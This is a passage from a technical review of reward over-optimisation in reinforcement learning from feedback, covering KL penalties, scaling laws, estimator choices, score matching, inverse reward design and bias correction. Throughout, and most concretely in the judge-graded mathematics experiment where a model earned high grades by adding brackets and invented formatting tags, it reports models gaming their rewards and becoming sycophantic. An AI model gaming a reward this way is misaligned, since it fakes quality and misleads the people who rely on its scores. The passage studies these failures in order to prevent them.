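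$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\big[\nabla p_t(x \mid x_0)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\big[p_t(x \mid x_0)\big]}$$

Here $x_0$ is an example from the dataset, $x$ is a noisy version at noise level $t$, and $p_t(x \mid x_0)$ is the known probability density of getting $x$ by adding noise to $x_0$. The formula works because the density of noisy examples is the average of $p_t(x \mid x_0)$ over the data. The training program replaces the averages in the formula with estimates from a few examples, and in one image task a single example was enough. It then penalises the model for departing from the resulting estimate, so errors in a pretrained model no longer affect the penalty.

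On a two-dimensional toy dataset, the method performed about as well as a penalty based on a good pretrained model, and much better when the pretrained model was poor. It also did better on a standard dataset of small images. These tasks are much simpler than generating high-resolution video, and a reference model trained on billions of examples may be a better guide than estimates from a small dataset.

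The data also have to suit the intended use. The videos that anchored Cosmos2.5 were high-quality clips of the kinds the team wanted it to generate. Arbitrary web videos could have lowered the model's quality, because developers had already improved it beyond its original pretraining data. For the same reason, raw web text would be a poor substitute for ARMOR's anchor answers, which a program had checked for correctness. Samples from the reference model are also the practical choice when its training data are unavailable.

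The choice matters most for properties that the reward does not measure. If developers trained one of the image generators in Alvero and colleagues' study to render text and anchored it to its own images, they would preserve its unrealistically attractive faces. Anchoring it to a representative set of photographs would pull it back towards ordinary faces. But if developers had already trained a generator to stop producing the violent images in its original data, anchoring it to those data would teach it to produce them again, whereas few of its own samples would be violent.

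## How strong should the pull towards the data be?

Designers also have to decide how strong to make whichever anchor they choose. If it is too strong, the model learns little from the reward, and if it is too weak, the model learns to exploit the reward's mistakes. Researchers have looked for the best strength by training models past it and measuring when they start to get worse.

### How the true reward rises and falls

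Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the human raters with a reward model of six billion parameters, the "gold" model. It chose the better answer from each pair, and they used 90,000 of its choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies while recording the gold model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

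They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, at first without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the program draws *n* answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. If *d* is the square root of the KL, the gold score followed these curves:

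$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, *a* measures the benefit of optimising and *b* the damage. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-*n* formula, which they chose using values of *n* up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

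Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak gold score at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) for best-of-*n* and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning, where the gold score is *b* × *d*. The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to *b*. With *a* = 1, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL. In these experiments, the right amount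 of optimisation therefore depended mainly on the reward model.

Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty with several different weights. At any given KL, the penalised models had higher proxy scores, as expected when training maximises proxy reward minus a KL penalty, but their gold scores were no higher. The penalty only made training settle at a lower KL, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also discourages large departures from a recent version of the model, so even the unpenalised runs were somewhat restrained.

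*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline.

Simple random noise in the reward model cannot explain why the true reward falls. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, the true reward still rises by half of every gain in the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to errors that grow as answers become less like the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

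### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL from the reference model.

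The dependence on *K* follows from the combined objective. Its highest possible value is β log *Z*, so no model's average reward can exceed β*K* + β log *Z*. If the reference model's outputs have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, then β log *Z* is σ²/2β above their average. The gain over the reference model is therefore limited by

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

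This holds for every β, and the limit is tightest at β = σ/√(2*K*), where it equals σ√(2*K*). The result depends on the normal distribution's thin tails. With heavy-tailed rewards, a small KL may allow a much larger change in reward.

The dependence on *M* arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about any others. Even someone who knew the true reward of all 2*M* could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of *N* independent draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln *N*) above the mean. If all the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 38%. Since the limits from *M* and *K* should match, Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL grow with ln *M*, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL.

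To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-*n* with *n* up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. A curve based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, but it fitted significantly worse than the √(ln *M*) curve for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the preference labels.

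Aouad and colleagues got similar results by reweighting samples to approximate the tilted distribution rather than by training a language model with the reward. Their KL budget may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL than best-of-*n* for the same gain.

The proof also shows that a reward model would be safe to optimise if it scored each answer at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. It would give an unfamiliar answer an average score, however impressive the answer looked. Any gain in the model's score would then, on average, come with an equal gain in true reward, so the true reward would level off without falling. Real reward models are often too confident about unfamiliar answers, which is why they need a limit on optimisation.

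### Weights, targets and stopping points

The most common approach is to fix β before training. Under the same assumption of normal rewards, the tilted distribution has a KL of σ²/(2β²) from the reference model. With σ = 1 and β = 0.25, this is 8. Halving β raises it to 32, and so does using a reward model whose scores are twice as spread out. A published setting such as β = 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman's method avoids this problem by calculating β from a desired rate of correct outputs.

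Another approach is to fix a target KL and adjust β, raising it when the KL is above the target and lowering it when the KL is below. This removes the dependence on the reward's scale, but the right target still depends on the training method. Best-of-*n* always samples from the original model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the changes made by earlier steps, and some of those changes raise the KL without affecting either reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while barely raising the KL.

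Early stopping requires no β. Engineers save versions of the model during training and keep the one that does best on an independent measure of quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments this worked as well as a penalty, but they could measure quality with a gold score. Without one, engineers have to rely on human ratings of a few versions or on indirect evidence, such as rising loss on the data, which Ye and colleagues treat as a warning sign.

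Some methods instead move the reference model during training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced it with the current model at regular intervals. In theory, this steadily weakens the pull towards the original reference. Each round multiplies the distribution by exp(reward/β), so *i* rounds multiply the original reference by exp(*i* × reward/β), which is equivalent to dividing β by *i* from the start.

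On a summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference model, according to a gold reward model. No fixed β matched the resets. They also helped two of the other three models and made almost no difference to the third. Resets and a smaller β have the same ideal distributions, so the extra benefit of resets must come from the path that training takes.

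If the reference model keeps moving, the model can eventually end up far from the data. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a moving reference model with a separate penalty for departing from the original image generator. The penalty's strength varies with the reward, so that the model can learn quickly at first but has less freedom to exploit the reward later.

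### Penalising only suspicious outputs

A single β gives the KL penalty the same weight whether an output's score is reliable or not. *GARDO*, a method for image generators, applies the penalty only to the images whose scores look least trustworthy, about 10% of each batch. The reasoning is that the penalty helps only when the proxy ranks outputs wrongly, and otherwise slows learning.

To find these images, the program compares the reward used in training with two other scoring models, ImageReward and a model that rates aesthetic quality. For each scoring model, it calculates an image's win rate, *w*, which is the share of the batch that the image beats. The uncertainty of image *x* is

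$$U(x) = w_{\text{training reward}}(x) - \operatorname{mean}\big(w_{\text{other models}}(x)\big).$$

Suppose the training reward measures how easily a program can read the text in an image. An image that beats 95% of the batch on this measure, but only 40% and 30% on the other two, has an uncertainty of 0.60 and would probably receive the penalty. If it beat 90% on both other measures, its uncertainty would be 0.05 and training could make it more common without a penalty.

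GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained. It gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group, but this weight never turns a below-average image into an above-average one.

A toy experiment compared GARDO with DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. The task was to find several separate clusters of high reward, one of which was very rare under the reference model. DDPO hardly increased the reward when β was large, and collapsed onto part of the high-reward region when β was small. GARDO found every cluster, including the rare one. On a real image generator trained to render text, ordinary reinforcement learning produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds, while GARDO kept more of the original quality and variety.

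Disagreement between scoring models is only a rough sign of error. A plain sign with large letters may deserve its high legibility score but get low scores from the other two models because it looks dull. Penalising it is reasonable if the designers also want attractive images, but then the other models serve to specify an additional goal rather than detect errors. If all three models give too high a score to images with the same fault, such as oversaturated colour, the uncertainty stays low and those images aren't penalised. Medina and Janet's molecule generator used a similar idea, but took its uncertainty estimates from the reward model itself.

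### One penalty, four results

Two teams that use the same β may still apply different penalties, because training programs estimate the KL from samples and can use different formulas to do it. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. One common estimate, K1, is −ln ρ. Another, K3, is ρ − 1 − ln ρ. Averaged over the model's own samples, both give the reverse KL, because the average of ρ is 1. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

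The program can use either estimate in two places. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that training makes heavily penalised answers less likely. Or it can add the estimate to the loss and adjust the parameters directly to reduce it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations by training two language models of seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward:

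| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Stable | Unstable |
| K3 | Collapsed | Stable |

The reasons are easiest to see for an output of a single token. When K1 is in the loss, its gradient is that of log *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the token it sampled. This gradient averages to zero over the model's samples because the probabilities add up to one. The penalty therefore adds noise to training but does not pull the model towards the reference model, whatever the value of β.

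With K3 in the loss, the average gradient is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}\,\nabla \log p(x) = -\sum_x p_0(x)\,\nabla \log p(x),$$

which is the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO made this combination popular. It does pull the model towards the reference, but at each token it reduces the forward KL and not the reverse KL that the written objective contains.

With K3 in the reward, the average update reduces the reverse KL minus the forward KL. In the earlier melody example, where the reference model writes half in major keys and half in minor, this difference is 0 at the start. It is 0.37 − 0.51 = −0.14 when the new model writes 90% in major keys, and 0.64 − 1.61 = −0.97 when it writes 99%. The penalty therefore rewards the model for writing fewer melodies in minor keys, which may explain why training collapsed.

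Only one of the four combinations, K1 in the reward, gives the correct gradient on average. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, correct gradients led to better results on mathematics and on physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training task. Their analysis assumes that the model learns from its own latest samples. Many large systems save time by training on samples from slightly older versions of the model. None of the four combinations is then exactly correct, though a KL penalty could still help to stabilise training.

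If a KL penalty seems useless in an experiment, the researchers may therefore have tested a faulty version of it. Comparisons are hard to interpret unless researchers report which KL estimate they used and where they put it.

### Does training need the penalty at all?

Several recent recipes for training language models leave out the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues give GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples on tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi's developers kept the penalty to stabilise training. The case for omitting it is that a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a reward model, and that the penalty keeps the model near its starting point even when it should move far away.

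*SAGE* tested the omission on a seven-billion-parameter model trained with a verifiable reward. The table gives average results on three sets of mathematics problems:

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL penalty | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE's reshaped reference | 28.4% | 72.9% |

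Without the penalty, the model earned substantially more reward in training but did slightly worse on the test problems, which *SAGE* describes as severe overfitting. Only the increase in training reward is clear, because test scores fell by just 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points, while results on the individual problem sets typically varied by one to six points between repeated runs. On one of the three sets, the model without the penalty did slightly better when given a single attempt.

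Removing the penalty had larger effects in Kruszewski and colleagues' experiment with computer-checked proofs. It raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered coverage over 256 attempts, so whether the penalty helped depends on how many attempts the user can make.

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) reports a better balance of reward and variety in image generation without a KL penalty. The method restrains the model in other ways. It first trains only five of the 20 denoising steps, then gradually adds the rest. It also estimates the reward of half-finished images, abandons the least promising and continues the best along several paths. The reward is CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt.

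Adding a KL penalty made the model less prone to reward hacking but reportedly worsened its overall performance. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's table for this comparison lists only the versions with a penalty. That table gives a success rate of 56% on difficult prompts, compared with 78% for the unpenalised method in another table, which may not use the same prompts or stage of training.

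Omitting the KL penalty was not enough by itself. DanceGRPO, which has neither that penalty nor iADD's restraints, matched prompts slightly better than iADD (0.389 against 0.383) but produced less variety (1.275 against 1.304). Neupane and colleagues have shown that a different restraint can work well on an older image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they have not shown that reinforcement learning is safe without any restraint.

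Ackermann and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on why results differ, because they changed the reward while keeping the models and problems the same. They trained two small language models on school mathematics. In one set of runs, a program checked the answers. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters graded them from 1 to 5, with the correct answer available to it. The table shows true accuracy after training:

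| | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Language-model judge, 0.5B | Language-model judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When a judge model graded them, the larger model's accuracy fell almost to zero without the penalty, because it learned to get high grades by adding brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty prevented most of this damage. Developers may therefore be right to drop the penalty when a program checks answers and to keep it when a model grades them.

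Training can still go wrong with a reliable checker. The program's reward also included points for formatting, and the smaller model trained without a penalty focused too much on these easy points. In another test, on harder mathematics, accuracy on the most difficult fifth of the problems fell from 15.2% after 250 training steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. The average reward is the same whether a given gain comes from easy problems or hard ones.

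Gradient regularisation, the method in the last row, restrains training without a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that true quality rarely changes sharply between very similar answers, so a narrow peak in the proxy reward is probably a mistake. Their method steers training towards broad peaks by penalising the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters. At each update, the program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly in that direction and computes the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to reduce the steepness. In one experiment this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

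Gradient regularisation also did well with a learned reward model. When a three-billion-parameter model answered general requests, 44.2% of its answers beat the reference answers with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. A single language model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so these figures measure how well each method matched that model's preferences, which might differ from people's.

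Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can also be wrong over a broad region. A reward model that overrates all long answers may have no narrow peak to avoid, and gradient regularisation could then push the model towards that error. Their theory also assumes that outputs vary continuously, which text does not. And because the method does not compare the model with the data or the reference model, it lacks the KL penalty's partial protection for qualities the reward leaves out, such as a natural style or a realistic mix of faces.

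## Can data be used to correct the reward itself?

The methods so far limit how far a model can follow a wrong reward, but they don't correct the reward. Data can help do that, most simply by showing what score a good answer should get.

### Aiming for the score of a human answer

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, train a language model to match the score of a human answer instead of seeking the highest score. For a prompt $x$ with a human answer $y_d$, called a demonstration, the new reward for the model's answer $y$ is

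$$r_{\text{match}}(x,y) = -\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

If the demonstration scores 4, an answer that scores 3 gets −1, one that scores 4 gets 0, and one that scores 10 gets −36. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation ignores differences in score above a threshold, but this method penalizes an answer that scores above the demonstration as much as one that scores equally far below it.

In the earlier medical example, the reward model gives 0 to a vague answer, 1 to a correct but incomplete one, and 2 to a detailed one with an invented dosage. If a doctor's demonstration scores 1, the new rewards are −1, 0 and −1. The tilted distribution then changes as follows:

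| | Vague | Incomplete | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Score matching, β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary reward, β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Score matching, β = 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.003 |

Weakening the KL penalty now moves the model towards the correct answer. But if the detailed answer were accurate and had a true reward of 2, score matching would suppress it just as strongly, because the method never targets a reward higher than the demonstration's.

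Rita and colleagues tested the method, without a KL penalty, on models with seven billion parameters. In the first task, the model continued Wikipedia passages, and the reward was the average log-probability of its tokens under a frozen language model. Maximising this reward produced repetitive text with an average of −0.19, well above that of human writing. With likelihood training on the passages, the average instead fell too low as the texts grew longer. Score matching kept the average within about 1% of the human level, even for texts much longer than those in training.

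In the second task, the model wrote film reviews, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive they were. Without a KL penalty, it earned nearly the maximum reward, but a larger language model rated the reviews' naturalness close to zero. Adding the penalty prevented this, though the best penalty weight β depended on the aim. The ratings were best at β = 0.1, while the model's scores came closest to the distribution of human scores at β = 0.3. Score matching did not require a search for β.

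The third task was to summarise posts from the website Reddit:

| | Reward model's score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 4.14 | 40 |
| Reward only | 5.64 | 95 |
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 0.12 | 3.92 | 136 |
| Score matching | 4.17 | 138 |
| Reward with tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 |
| Score matching, reward and length | 4.23 | 39 |

Matching the reward model's score left the summaries more than three times as long as the human ones. Their length became normal only when the team added length as a second score to match, so the method corrects only what somebody has thought to measure. A carefully tuned length penalty did about as well in the judge's ratings, which suggests that score matching is mainly useful for saving tuning. The task is also a weak test of protection against reward hacking, because the judge rated the summaries highly even when training only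 maximised the reward.

The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and Rita and colleagues acknowledge that it reproduces biases in the demonstrations. It can also fail to match how people respond when their answers vary. If two people's answers to the same prompt score 2 and 6, the model does best by always producing answers that score 4, although neither person's answer had that score.

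### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers without demonstrations still know which situations they had in mind when they wrote a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this knowledge to infer what the designers wanted.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward does not penalise it, and a robot that optimises the reward as written may drive through it. But Alice tested her reward only on ground without lava, where a reward that penalised lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour, so her choice of reward gives no information about lava.

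To make this precise, suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the robot's behaviour, $w \cdot \phi$, with unknown weights $w$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that Alice's written reward produces in the training situation. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour in that situation. Bayes' rule then gives

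$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\kappa\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

Here κ measures how reliable the designer is, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by $Z(w)$ stops a set of weights from seeming likely just because it gives every behaviour a high value.

In Alice's training situation, the lava feature is zero whatever the robot does, so the weight on lava has no effect on the fraction and keeps its prior probabilities. The robot then samples several possible sets of weights and chooses the path whose worst result across those sets is best. If the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and 5, it treats each lava square as worth −10 and goes around.

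Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred the true reward entered lava less often than those that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The advantage was smaller when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on familiar kinds of terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

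The experiment did not include generative models, and several of its simplifications would be hard to apply to them. Calculating $Z(w)$ requires knowing what behaviour each possible reward would produce, which for a language model could mean a separate training run for each reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid part of this work by treating the written reward as κ demonstrations with average features $\tilde\phi$, but the program still has to solve a planning problem. The true reward must also be close to a weighted sum of known features, and nobody has a list of the features that make a melody beautiful.

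The inference also assumes that designers make mistakes at random, but most of Booth and colleagues' participants made the same mistake of ignoring how rewards add up. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, not just lava. This is a serious drawback for a molecule generator, which is meant to find new molecules.

The reasoning still applies to cases such as the carbon chains in *Sequence Tutor*, which Jaques and colleagues had to penalise by hand. Their reward for solubility in octanol was reasonable for ordinary molecules, but its high score for a long carbon chain was weak evidence that anyone wanted one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate reward for each situation. It treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward, so a designer need not find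 a single formula that works everywhere. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true rewards need not come from the same set as the written ones, so a designer can write a simple reward while the program considers more complicated true rewards that could explain it.

### What people's comparisons add to a reward

When nobody can write a suitable reward, developers usually fit a reward model $r$ to people's comparisons, so that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

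$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(b)-r(a)\big)}$$

An answer that scores one point more than another should win about 73% of the time. Anything that helps predict people's choices can therefore raise the score, whether or not it makes the answer better.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured what people favoured in seven widely used sets of comparisons. They trained a small network to describe the difference between two answers with a few recognisable features, then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. On LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold text raised this chance by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31 points.

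Preferences differed between datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while annotators for two other datasets disliked them. In one of those two, HH-RLHF, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win. Developers who mix such datasets may therefore be training on contradictory preferences. These estimates are correlations, so they do not prove that formatting caused people to choose an answer, but a reward model can still learn the correlations. When Movva and colleagues relabelled harmful examples from LMArena, a safety score improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

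People also tend to favour answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that balancing the topics does not remove this bias. If people on both sides of an issue prefer agreement, the reward model can learn to reward agreement in general. One cause of the bias is that a rater who shares a user's mistaken belief may prefer an answer that confirms it.

Developers who try to remove a known bias can easily overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested for length bias on mathematics questions, where an answer can be much wordier and still be correct. An older reward model scored wordy answers higher, while some of the best current ones scored them lower. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that correcting for length left a second bias in place.

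### When removing one bias strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting one bias can make another worse. The paper describes biases in terms of features, measurable properties of an answer such as its length or how confident it sounds. A feature is spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the other features are known.

To measure a reward model's reliance on each feature, they approximate its scores on a fixed set of answers, the audit set, by a weighted sum of the features. If $g_i$ is the weight on feature $\phi_i$, the standard correction is

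$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the audit set, the corrected score no longer relies on feature *i*, and its reliance on the other features is unchanged, so the correction always passes this test. But a model trained on the corrected score will write answers unlike those in the audit set.

A simplified case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that length, confidence and quality are normally distributed in the reference model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that only quality matters. The reward model adds *a* points for each unit of length. Under a reverse KL penalty, removing this term changes the average of every feature by

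$$-\frac{a}{\beta} \times \text{(the feature's correlation with length)}$$

Let *a* = 1 and β = 0.5. Suppose that the reference model's longer answers tend to sound less confident (a correlation of −0.4) and to be slightly better (0.3). Removing the reward for length then shortens answers by 2 standard deviations, raises confidence by 0.8 and lowers quality by 0.6. Quality falls because the reward for length also favoured better answers, even though length has no value in itself.

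If the correlation between length and quality were −0.3 instead, the same correction would raise quality by 0.6. The audit set need not come from the reference model, so its results could be identical in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the audit set can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it uses the true reward of every answer in the set. They classify the outcomes by comparing models trained before and after the correction:

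| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The right-hand column includes any change in another feature's average, even a reduction in a second bias, so a "contaminated success" may sometimes be an improvement. Lamparth and colleagues add another category for corrections whose outcome depends on the choice of audit set.

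To look for substitution in practice, they trained a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with a learned reward and a KL penalty. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran the training four times at each of three values of λ:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
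| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and a measure of sycophancy did not change. With λ = 0, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the length penalty caused the changes in both. However, the experiment does not show that greater confidence caused the errors, because a strong penalty may lower accuracy directly by leaving the model less room to work out an answer.

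The team then re-tested, on five reward models, a published method that subtracts the general trend between reward and length. Across all answers to a set of general requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a program that picks the best of several answers compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newest reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. In one case, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 percentage points. The correction from *One Bias After Another*, a paper Lamparth and Fein had co-written, did better and improved results with four of the five reward models.

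Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases. In five, true performance fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported better results from the trained model but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction changed the trained model's true performance. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different reference models, or to select their best answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These measurements can detect substitution only among the features that researchers choose to measure.

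### Giving doubtful scores less influence

Correcting particular biases requires identifying them first. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) instead presents SignCert-PO, a method that reduces the influence of any score whose effect would reverse if the reward model were slightly different. It doesn't need the original comparisons or a second reward model.

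In GRPO and similar algorithms, an answer's advantage is its score minus its group's average score. A small error in a score matters most when it gives the advantage the wrong sign, because training then reinforces an answer it should discourage.

A reward model usually ends by multiplying a list of numbers that describes the answer, $h_j$, by a list of weights, $w$. The advantage is therefore $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average list. Changing the weights by a distance *d* can change the advantage by at most *d* times the length of $h_j - \bar h$. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is

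$$d_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/d_j$, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 1, but one is at a distance of 2 from the group's average and the other at a distance of 10, so their values of $d_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage becomes 0.6 and the second becomes −1, so training discourages the unusual answer despite its good score. The program sets ε so that a chosen share of the advantages in each batch change sign (40% in one test).

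Ono and colleagues measured how often a model's answers beat human-written ones according to a stronger "gold" reward model, or GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger models. The table compares SignCert-PO with ordinary training and with the best of three rival methods for handling unreliable rewards:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Best rival | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
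| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| General requests, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| General requests, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six tests and took almost no extra time. It helped most when the reward model was small or was trained on few comparisons. On general requests, ordinary training made both models worse than before training, while SignCert-PO improved them. The larger model's gain, however, was within the variation between runs. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the same gold win rate that they report, which developers without a gold model could not do.

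The method also does not replace the KL penalty. With β = 0.001, true quality collapsed under both SignCert-PO and ordinary training. Another limitation is that $d_j$ measures how easily a sign would change, not whether it is wrong. If thousands of comparisons have taught a reward model to favour headings and bold text by a wide margin, a small change to its weights will not reverse that preference, so SignCert-PO will leave it largely in place.

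## When does closeness to the data fail to stop a wrong reward?

A corrected reward still contains some errors. Most methods limit the damage by keeping the model close to a reference, but this can fail. Gao and colleagues found that true reward fell as language models moved away from their reference, and Ye and colleagues' video model deteriorated while its KL divergence stayed level. Several mathematical results describe how a model can stay close to its reference by the usual measure and still be useless or harmful.

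### A high reward at almost no KL

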